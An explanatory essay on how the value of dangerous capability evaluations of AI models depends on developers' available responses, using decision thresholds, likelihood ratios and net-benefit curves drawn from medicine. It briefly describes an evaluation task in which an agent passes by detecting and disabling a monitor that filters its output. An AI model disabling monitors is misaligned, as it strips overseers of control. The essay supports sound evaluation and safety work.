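# How the value of dangerous capability evaluations depends on the available responses

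## What dangerous capability evaluations are and what decisions they inform

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding someone through making a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. AI developers run these tests during training and before release, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research non-profit METR. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. The value of a test therefore depends on the developer's options as well as the test's accuracy. A developer who can only release a model or withhold it may have little use for a finely graded result, because many different grades would lead to the same choice.

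*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed adding tests for extreme risks to the tests for bias, truthfulness and toxicity that researchers were already running on language models. Extreme risks here means harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper's 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They listed nine kinds of capability to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and deception. They also distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, from "alignment evaluations", which measure what it tends to do. For example, a model might be able to plan an attack but refuse every request to do so. To measure ability alone, testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards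 that make it refuse.

By 2024 Google DeepMind had a working suite of dangerous capability evaluations. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024), a talk on the company's approach, described tests of hacking, persuasion, "self-proliferation" (whether a model could keep copies of itself running on money it had earned) and a model's awareness of its own situation. Phuong cautioned that passing the tests required far less ability than would justify drastic action.

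### What the tests cover

Tests for biological and chemical risks measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Some use multiple-choice questions about virology, and others are trials in which people write laboratory plans with the model's help.

Cyber tests are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Real attacks involve dozens of linked steps, so AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported the following month that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,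 so these results are only limited evidence of how the models would perform against well-guarded targets.

Autonomy tests measure the skills a model would need to act outside human control. In one DeepMind task that Phuong described, an agent has to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks swear words from its output. The agent passes only if it notices the monitor and disables it.

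The worry about AI research is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The evidence on this risk comes from a more varied mix of sources. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Two months later, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model at tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

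Dangerous capability evaluations vary widely in the resources they require. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the common approaches. A developer can simply compare benchmark scores. If a new model does consistently worse at biology than one already on the market without safeguards, it is probably no more dangerous. If that comparison is not reassuring, the developer can test for a particular skill whose absence experts believe holds attackers back, such as hands-on laboratory work. The most demanding approach is to simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish, with some participants using the model and some not.

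### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. One test it reports is a trial of whether the model helps people write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic chose this task as representative of the specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic biological agents.

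The participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or biodefence, and each had 16 hours. Six used only the internet, ten had help from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had help from a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked alone with extra tools. Graders scored every protocol on a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical-failure gates, each for a mistake that would ruin the procedure by itself. Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures among participants using the model.

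Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the newer model seems to have helped more, though the groups were small. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0. The best protocol from a participant still had two critical failures, and no participant produced a complete protocol.

The trial was negative by its own benchmark, but other tests in the same domain were not. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks that it carried out by itself, against a benchmark of 0.80. It scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.221. More than a dozen specialists also probed the model directly and gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means saving an expert meaningful time.

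Anthropic had to judge from all this whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company found it hard to be confident either way and applied protections regardless. It used classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and controlled which users could be exempted from them. With these protections in place, it put the remaining catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible".

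### From a score to a response

Going from a figure such as 4.3 failures to a decision about release requires several inferences. The first is that the score reflects what the model can do. A test with twelve people working on one virus samples the model's capability, and a different set-up might reveal more. In the cyber tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the largest computing budget AISI allowed.

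The capability then has to help an attacker. Evaluators call this help "uplift", meaning the difference between what someone can do with the model and what the same person could do without it, which is why the virology trial needed a group with only the internet. An attacker with a good protocol must still produce the virus, and Anthropic stressed that carrying out this protocol is difficult even for experts. Some researchers measure uplift in the laboratory instead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory work with or without AI models.

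The developer must then use the uplift to estimate the probability that a given release leads to a specified harm. That probability depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what besides missing knowledge might stop them, including the difficulty of obtaining materials, and how well safeguards hold. This risk estimate is much less precise than the evaluation score it started from. The developer chooses a response only after making it.

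*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people who design evaluations work backwards from the decision, since the right test depends on which decision it informs. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system into use and fears that it would enable ordinary software developers to attack critical infrastructure. The official narrows the concern to developers who work at the facilities. These insiders can already program and know the network, so testing the system's general coding skill or its ability to research a target from outside would add little. They lack the ability to move from one machine to another inside the network without detection, so that is the capability to test. The threshold for danger is whether the system can produce code for this that standard security software would probably miss.

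Many leading developers fix part of the chain in advance through a safety framework, a published policy that links capability findings to required safeguards or release decisions. The Frontier Model Forum noted that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one by April 2025. The frameworks name capabilities that would create intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and evaluations are meant to establish whether a model has them. The frameworks therefore tie the response to a capability and leave the probability of harm largely implicit. Gekker and colleagues favour this arrangement because they want experts to agree on the criteria while designing the test, rather than argue about them after seeing the results.

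The threshold can still be vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2 and agreed that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, but wanted to know what higher score would have crossed it.

### The parts of a decision under uncertainty

Decision theory breaks any choice of this kind into a few parts. Suppose a host must decide on Friday where to hold a party on Saturday. The *states* are the ways the world might turn out, here rain or no rain. The *options* are the things the host can do, here use the garden or rent a hall. A *payoff* is the value of one option in one state. Say the garden is worth 100 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, while the hall is worth 60 either way.

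The *prior* is the probability of a state before new evidence arrives. It rains on 30% of days at this time of year, so the prior probability of rain is 30%. Weighting the payoffs by their probabilities gives the garden an expected value of 70 and the hall 60, so the host plans for the garden.

Then the host checks a forecast. In the past, it has predicted rain before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 such Saturdays, 30 are rainy, and rain is forecast for 24 of them. The other 70 are dry, and rain is forecast for 14 of them. So after a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is 24 in 38, or 63%. This revised probability is called the *posterior*. It lowers the expected value of the garden to 37, so the host should take the hall. After a dry forecast, the posterior is 6 in 62, or about 10%, and the host should keep the party in the garden.

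For an AI developer, the simplest pair of states is that a model would, or would not, give attackers enough help to matter. The options include releasing, restricting, delaying and withholding the model, and a developer can combine them. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms, one with strong safeguards for the general public and a more open one for approved organisations. The payoffs have to cover errors in both directions, since releasing a dangerous model can do great harm and restricting a harmless one loses its benefits. The prior comes from earlier models and the trend across them, and an evaluation serves as the forecast.

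### The argument for fine-grained options

A set of options is *coarse* when few of them are ever the best choice at some level of risk, and *fine-grained* when many are. Adding an option doesn't necessarily make the set more fine-grained. If the host could also rent a second hall that was worse and more expensive than the first, the set would be just as coarse, because the second hall would never be the best choice.

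With these terms, the claim that dangerous capability evaluations need fine-grained options becomes a short argument:

1. An evaluation is useful only if some result would change the response.
2. With coarse options, few changes in the estimated risk change the response.
3. Real evaluations seldom move the estimate that far.
4. So evaluations are useful only with fine-grained options.

The party example shows why someone might believe this. Suppose the forecast is poor and predicts rain before 50% of rainy days and 35% of dry ones. The chance of rain is then 38% after a forecast of rain and 25% after a dry forecast. The garden has an expected value of 62 in the first case and 75 in the second, while the hall is worth 60 in both. The host should choose the garden either way, so checking the forecast doesn't help, even though it shifts the odds. Now suppose the host could also use a tent, worth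 85 on a dry day and 30 on a wet one. The garden is still the best choice at a 25% chance of rain, but at 38% the tent is better, with an expected value of 64. The same forecast is now worth checking because it can change the host's choice.

Developers already apply a version of the opening premise. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Under the argument's stricter standard, a result that changes the risk assessment but not the response has no value.

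The argument depends heavily on how weak real evaluations are, because the better forecast changed the host's plans even when the only options were a garden and a hall. The words "few" and "seldom" strictly support only the milder conclusion that evaluations are rarely useful to a developer with coarse options. Any of the three premises could be wrong, and the sections below test each one.

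## The level of risk at which a decision changes

In the party example, the garden and the hall have the same expected value when the chance of rain is 40%. Decision theorists call this the *threshold probability*, the risk at which two options are equally good and the best choice switches from one to the other. Only the better of the two forecasts moved the host's estimate past 40%.

A decision-maker with two options has one risk threshold. A test can change the decision only if at least one possible result would move the estimated risk across that threshold. Whether having only a few options makes a test useless therefore depends on how close the estimated risk was to the threshold before the test.

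### Deriving the threshold from the costs of errors

The threshold follows from how much the host loses by each of two mistakes. Renting the hall on a dry day loses 40, because the party is worth 60 when it would have been worth 100 in the garden. Using the garden on a wet day loses 60, because the party is worth 0 when it would have been worth 60 in the hall. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 40 × (1 − p) for the hall and 60 × p for the garden. The two are equal at the threshold, where p = 40 / (40 + 60), or 40%.

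The same steps work for an AI developer. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, where the developer withholds a safe model, and M the cost of a miss, where it releases a dangerous one. Then:

threshold probability = F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of F to M matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The threshold odds are F / M, so if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold odds are 1 to 99 and the threshold probability is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the same rule for AI models. The best policy is to deploy when the odds that a model is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, where L is the harm from deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay.

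### The threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of this choice, in which treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above C / (C + B), where C is the harm of treating someone who is healthy and B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a US textbook chapter, points out that this threshold is 50% when the two are equal and lower for most treatments, since most do more good to the sick than harm to the healthy. For antibiotics against pneumonia it may be under 10%.

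Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Without treatment, a patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying in the short term, and blood thinners reduce this to 2%. The drugs also give a patient without a clot a 1% chance of fatal bleeding. The benefit is 8 percentage points and the harm is 1, so the threshold for treatment is a 1/9 (about 11%) probability of a clot.

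Pauker and Kassirer added testing as a third choice, alongside treating and not treating, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Tests carry risks of their own, so a doctor shouldn't test everyone. According to the paper, the doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", treat without testing when it is above a "test-treatment threshold", and test only when it is between the two.

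In Habbema's example, an X-ray of the veins shows for certain whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. If the chance of a clot is below 2.5%, the X-ray is more dangerous than leaving the patient alone. Above 80%, it is more dangerous than giving the drugs without testing. The range in which testing is worthwhile is wide because the X-ray is perfectly accurate, and it would be narrower for a less accurate test.

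### A test for a dangerous model

Suppose a developer can release a model openly or withhold it. Release is worth +10 if the model is safe and −990 if it is dangerous, and withholding is worth 0 either way. If the model has probability p of being dangerous, the expected value of release is 10 × (1 − p) − 990 × p, or 10 − 1,000p. This is zero at p = 1%, so the developer should release below 1% and withhold above it.

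As before, "dangerous" means that the model would give attackers enough help to matter. The −990 is an average over the possible outcomes of releasing such a model, including the one where nobody attacks. If "dangerous" meant that a catastrophe would definitely follow, the payoff would have to be the full loss from the catastrophe, and p the much smaller probability that one happens. Mixing the two definitions would count the uncertainty about an attack twice. *The threshold model revisited* finds a similar double counting in medicine, where the definition of a disease sometimes includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent.

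A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and gives the rest an all-clear. The strength of each result is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result for a dangerous model divided by its probability for a safe one. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, and an all-clear has one of 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

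An alarm can change the decision only if it raises the odds from below 1/99 to above it, so the prior odds must be more than 1/99 divided by 4.5, a probability of about 0.22%. An all-clear can change the decision only if it lowers the odds from above 1/99 to below it, so the prior odds must be less than 1/99 divided by 0.125, a probability of about 7.5%. The test is therefore useful only for priors between 0.22% and 7.5%.

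| Prior risk | After an alarm | After an all-clear | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.01% | Release either way |
| 5% | 19.1% | 0.65% | Withhold after an alarm, release after an all-clear |
| 10% | 33.3% | 1.37% | Withhold either way |

At a prior of 0.1%, most alarms are false. Out of 100,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test catches 90 of them, but it also raises 19,980 false alarms. An alarm therefore raises the estimated risk from 0.1% to about 0.45%, which is still less than half of the threshold.

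Without a test, the developer would withhold a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, the test clears 760 safe ones and 5 dangerous ones, so a cleared model has a 5 in 765 (about 0.7%) chance of being dangerous, and the developer can release it. The test result therefore decides whether the developer releases the model, even though the test is far from perfect and the developer has only two options. This is a counterexample to the claim that evaluations need fine-grained options to be useful.

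An all-clear reduces a 10% risk by a factor of seven, to 1.37%. This is a much larger fall in percentage points than when the risk starts at 5%, but 1.37% is still too high.

The test is equally accurate in all three cases, but its usefulness also depends on the prior and, through the threshold, on the stakes. If the loss from a dangerous release were 90 instead of 990, the threshold would be 10% and the useful range would run from 2.4% to 47%. That range would include the developer with a prior of 10%, who should then use the result, but would still exclude the developer with a prior of 0.1%.

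The same is true of the exercise test for heart disease. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a patient with typical chest pain has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease before the test and a 76% chance after a normal result. Most doctors would still start drug treatment at 76%, so the test doesn't change their decision.

A more accurate test can change the decision over a wider range of priors, but which kind of accuracy matters depends on the prior. The developer at 10% needs a test that misses fewer dangerous models, and raising its sensitivity from 90% to 93% would be enough for an all-clear to change the decision. The developer at 0.1% needs fewer false alarms, and would have to cut them from 20% of safe models to under 9%. For the first kind of problem, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that an all-clear must have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / (L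 × prior odds). A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times worse than a delay (L = 100) would need a ratio of at most 0.01, which can take thousands of trials if failures are rare.

These ranges assume that the test is free and causes no delay. Near the edges of its range, a test gains very little even when it changes the decision, because the two options are then almost equally good. Even a small expense or delay would make the test not worth running there.

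The ranges also assume that the test gives only two results. Most evaluations produce a score, and converting it to an alarm or an all-clear discards information. Suppose that 30% of dangerous models but only 1% of safe ones get an extremely high score. That score has a likelihood ratio of 30, which would raise a prior of 0.1% to 2.9% and stop the release. A finely graded result can therefore help even a developer with only two options. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that Pauker and Kassirer's zones lead doctors to test too little, because the zones treat a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed, although the best cut-off for a graded result varies with the prior.

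### Who sets the threshold

The "thresholds" in developers' safety frameworks are mostly capabilities that trigger responses, not threshold probabilities, and few developers publish anything close to a threshold probability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

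A company that doesn't state a risk threshold still defines acceptable risk implicitly through the protections it chooses, as Stelling and colleagues note. For instance, a developer that releases a model openly at an estimated risk of 2% is acting as if a dangerous release were at most 49 times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe model. Unless the company writes this judgement down, outsiders can't easily challenge it and can't tell whether the company has relaxed it.

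The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more. It has signatories establish "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the code with company frameworks. The companies still choose the thresholds themselves.

Developers have reasons for being vague. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can draw on historical data and well-understood kinds of failure. US aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants at an AISI and OECD workshop on thresholds countered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. *Risk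 thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account of the workshop, adds that thresholds involve many value judgements, which a precise number can hide.

The lack of data mainly makes the risk hard to estimate, though. A developer can say how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm without knowing how likely either is. There are also methods for finding someone's threshold. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose asking doctors to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment, and how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 considers the first mistake twice as bad and so has a threshold of one third. This scale wouldn't work well for catastrophes, because the lowest threshold above zero that whole-number answers can express is about 1%,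 from answers of 100 and 1.

### Why developers and the public may differ

A developer receives only some of the benefits of a release and bears only some of the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus its own share of the harm, whereas a social planner counts everyone's benefits and losses. Suppose that the developer in the example gets 5 of the 10 units of benefit as profit and would bear 99 of the 990 units of harm. Its threshold is then 5 / (5 + 99), or 4.8%, compared with 1% for the public. It would want to release a model with a 3% risk that the public would want withheld.

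Competition can widen the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals. If this developer lost 5 units because customers left when it withheld the model, its threshold would double to 9.6%.

Legal liability has the opposite effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies will spend as little as they can on checking their AI systems if they don't pay for failures, and more as their liability increases. But more liability can also push the developer's threshold below the public's. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm, and lost no customers by waiting, its threshold would be 5 / (5 + 990), or 0.5%. It would then withhold some models that the public would be better off having, because it would pay for all the harm from a disaster but get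 only half the benefit of a success.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average rating of all 98 statements, at −1.43. Respondents also disagreed, on average, that governments alone should set them (−0.42), and agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

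Governments may impose their own thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

It isn't clear what threshold the public would choose. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities of likely voters in both US parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation, but that preference doesn't show how strict they want the standards to be. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% of respondents agreed that the benefits were greater, 37% disagreed, and most of the rest were neutral.

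### Disagreement by a factor of ten or more

People who agree on all the facts can have very different thresholds. The economist Charles Jones asked what risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that AI might bring. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, which is one standard assumption, the acceptable risk is about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same kind of assumptions and cautions that they come from studies of individuals' consumption choices, which may be a poor guide to the risks humanity should accept.

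*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, arrives at a vastly lower number. It starts from British nuclear waste policy, which limits the risk of killing about five people to one in a million per year. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of roughly one in a million billion per year, and the paper argues that the limit should be far lower still.

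People who disagree about the facts may also estimate different losses from a release. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. Someone who expects attackers to have an equally good model within months will think that a release adds little harm. If that belief lowers their estimate of the loss from 990 to 90, their threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

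The table shows what such disagreements do to the test in the example. The benefit of releasing a safe model is 10 throughout.

| Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Threshold | Priors at which the test can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 2.4% to 47% |
| 990 | 1% | 0.22% to 7.5% |
| 9,990 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.79% |

Three board members with these three thresholds might all put the risk of a new model at 5%. Before the test, only the member with the 10% threshold wants to release it. An alarm would raise their estimate to 19.1%, and all three would want to withhold the model. An all-clear would lower it to 0.65%, and the members with thresholds of 10% and 1% would both want to release it. Either result brings these two members into agreement without resolving their difference in values.

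The member with the 0.1% threshold would still withhold after an all-clear, so the test is no use to them. For any given threshold, the test is useful over a range of priors that spans a factor of 36 in odds (4.5 divided by 0.125). If two people's threshold odds differ by more than that, the test can't change both their minds at any shared prior. Disagreement about the prior causes the same problem, because putting the odds of danger ten times higher affects the decision in the same way as considering a miss ten times as bad.

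When costs are uncertain, Habbema advises working out the threshold for the whole plausible range. If the benefit of blood thinners is between 5 and 15 times the harm, the threshold lies between about 6% and 16%. Doctors can then act with confidence outside that interval and weigh other considerations inside it. The three board members' thresholds run from 0.1% to 10%, and the risk after an all-clear is still within that interval. An all-clear would lower a prior of 5% to 0.1% only if the test caught about 98.5% of dangerous models instead of 90%.

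## Net benefit and decision curves

A test can change a decision and still gain the decision-maker very little. Medical statisticians measure the gain with *net benefit*, which is the number of cases a test correctly flags minus the number it wrongly flags, with the wrong ones weighted by how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold probability.

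In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced a method meant to account for the consequences of a model's predictions using only the data on which researchers had tested the model. Researchers could already measure how accurately a model predicted disease, but accuracy measures leave out what happens to patients as a result of the predictions. A full decision analysis would include those consequences, but it usually required extra data on costs, harms and preferences. By 2023, close to 2,000 papers a year mentioned decision curve analysis in their abstracts.

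### What accuracy measures leave out

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a standard measure of accuracy. The ROC curve plots the share of ill patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, as the cut-off for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has one of 1.0.

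The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The patients' order and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would now hear that his risk was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. The altered model has lost its *calibration*, meaning that its predicted risks no longer match how often the disease occurs.

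Calibration and the AUC together don't show whether a doctor should use a model. Suppose a new test's specificity is 10 percentage points higher than the old test's, but its sensitivity is 5 points lower. The better choice depends on how harmful missing a case is compared with treating someone unnecessarily (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*).

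Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describe a comparison of two calculators for the risk of prostate cancer. One had an AUC of 0.67 and the other 0.61, but the first was less well calibrated. The decision curve showed that the choice between them was largely irrelevant. At thresholds up to 30%, neither did better than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Few men would want their risk to be above 30% before agreeing to a biopsy.

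### Calculating net benefit

For a group of n cases and a threshold probability p:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

The last fraction is the threshold odds, which equal the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Multiplying false positives by these odds puts them in the same unit as true positives.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) uses an invented study of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with cancer. A urologist is willing to do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%. Nine of those 10 biopsies would be unnecessary, so the harm of each unnecessary biopsy is counted as one ninth of the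 benefit of finding a cancer.

- Biopsy all the men: 25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7%
- Biopsy the men with a positive marker: 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4%

The urologist should therefore ignore the marker and biopsy everyone. The marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers, and at this exchange rate the missed cancers slightly outweigh the spared biopsies. A net benefit of 16.4% is as good as finding 16.4 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

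### Reading a decision curve

To draw a decision curve, a researcher repeats this calculation across a range of thresholds and adds two reference lines. The line for "treat none" is flat at zero, because a doctor who treats nobody has no true or false positives. The line for "treat all" starts at the share of patients who have the disease. It falls as the threshold rises, because each unnecessary treatment counts for more, and reaches zero where the threshold equals that share. At any threshold, the best strategy is the one with the highest line.

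In the marker example, "biopsy all" has the highest net benefit up to a threshold of about 11%, and the marker has the highest from there to the top of the plausible range. At a threshold of 20%, the marker has a net benefit of 9.5%, compared with 6.25% for biopsying everyone. So a man who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk should have one regardless of his marker result, while a man who would want one only if his risk were at least 20% should rely on the marker.

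*A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to 740 men in Gothenburg who had a biopsy after a raised PSA result. The biopsies found cancer in 192 of them. A model based on age and PSA alone had an AUC of 0.68, and adding three related blood markers raised it to 0.83. The table gives the results for a man who would want a biopsy if his risk of cancer was 20% or more. The net benefits were calculated from the study's counts, with each unnecessary biopsy weighted by a quarter.

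| Strategy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everyone | 192 | 548 | 0.074 |
| Use age and PSA | 153 | 336 | 0.093 |
| Use age, PSA and three more markers | 161 | 155 | 0.165 |

The fullest model missed 31 cancers, including 3 of the 40 high-grade ones, but it avoided 393 unnecessary biopsies. Its advantage over biopsying everyone is equivalent to sparing more than a third of the men a biopsy without missing any cancer. It also had the highest net benefit at every threshold from 10% to 40%, the range the researchers had considered plausible in advance, so men with quite different attitudes to biopsies could all use it.

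These figures leave out the burden of the test itself. *Reporting and interpreting decision curve analysis* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2018) accounts for it by taking the reciprocal of the gain in net benefit. In the paper's data from 3,616 patients, adding an ultrasound scan to a model raised net benefit by 0.0114, so the scan is worthwhile for a doctor who would scan 88 patients (1 / 0.0114) to find one more high-grade cancer.

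### A thousand imagined releases

The same calculation works for the developer who can release a model openly or withhold it. Withholding takes the place of treatment, so withholding a dangerous model is a true positive and withholding a safe one is a false positive.

Among 1,000 releases like the one with a 5% prior, 50 models would be dangerous and 950 would be safe. The earlier test would give 45 true positives (90% of the dangerous models) and 190 false positives (20% of the safe ones). The threshold is 1%, so each false positive counts as 1/99 of a true positive.

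- Follow the test: 45/1,000 − 190/1,000 × 1/99 = 0.0431
- Withhold everything: 50/1,000 − 950/1,000 × 1/99 = 0.0404
- Release everything: 0

The test's net benefit is 0.00268 higher than that of withholding everything. Each true positive avoids a loss of 990 payoff units, so the test gains 0.00268 × 990 = 2.65 payoff units per model.

Adding up the payoffs gives the same result. A developer who follows the test releases 760 safe models, which are worth 7,600 units in total, and 5 dangerous ones, which together lose 4,950. The net gain is 2,650 units, or 2.65 per model. A developer who withholds every model gains nothing. The gain from testing is small compared with the 10 units that a safe release is worth. If the expense and delay of testing came to more than 2.65 units per model, this developer would do better to withhold every model without testing it.

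The next table shows how the comparison changes with the threshold.

| Threshold | Withhold everything | Follow the test | Release everything | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0490 | 0.0448 | 0 | Withhold everything |
| 1% | 0.0404 | 0.0431 | 0 | Follow the test |
| 5% | 0 | 0.0350 | 0 | Follow the test |
| 10% | −0.0556 | 0.0239 | 0 | Follow the test |
| 25% | −0.2667 | −0.0183 | 0 | Release everything |

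The test is the best strategy for thresholds between 0.65% and 19.1%, which are the risks after an all-clear and after an alarm.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of cases that a test classifies correctly, would be badly misleading here because it gives both kinds of error the same weight, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. The test classifies 805 of the 1,000 models correctly. Calling every model safe would be correct for 950, but releasing them all would cause an average loss of 40 units per model.

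Accuracy is nevertheless a very common measure in machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. A related measure, the F1 score, combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that a test flags. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) found that the F1 score too can favour the wrong test when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

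### Filters that screen many requests

Net benefit carries over well to misuse filters, which screen large numbers of requests or accounts. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that the developer considers letting one through 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless request. One filter catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless ones. Those 5,000 false positives cancel out about 5 true positives, which leaves a net benefit of 90 per million requests. A stricter filter catches 99 but wrongly blocks 20,000, so its net benefit is 79. The developer should choose the stricter filter only if it considers a miss more than 3,750 times as bad as a false alarm.

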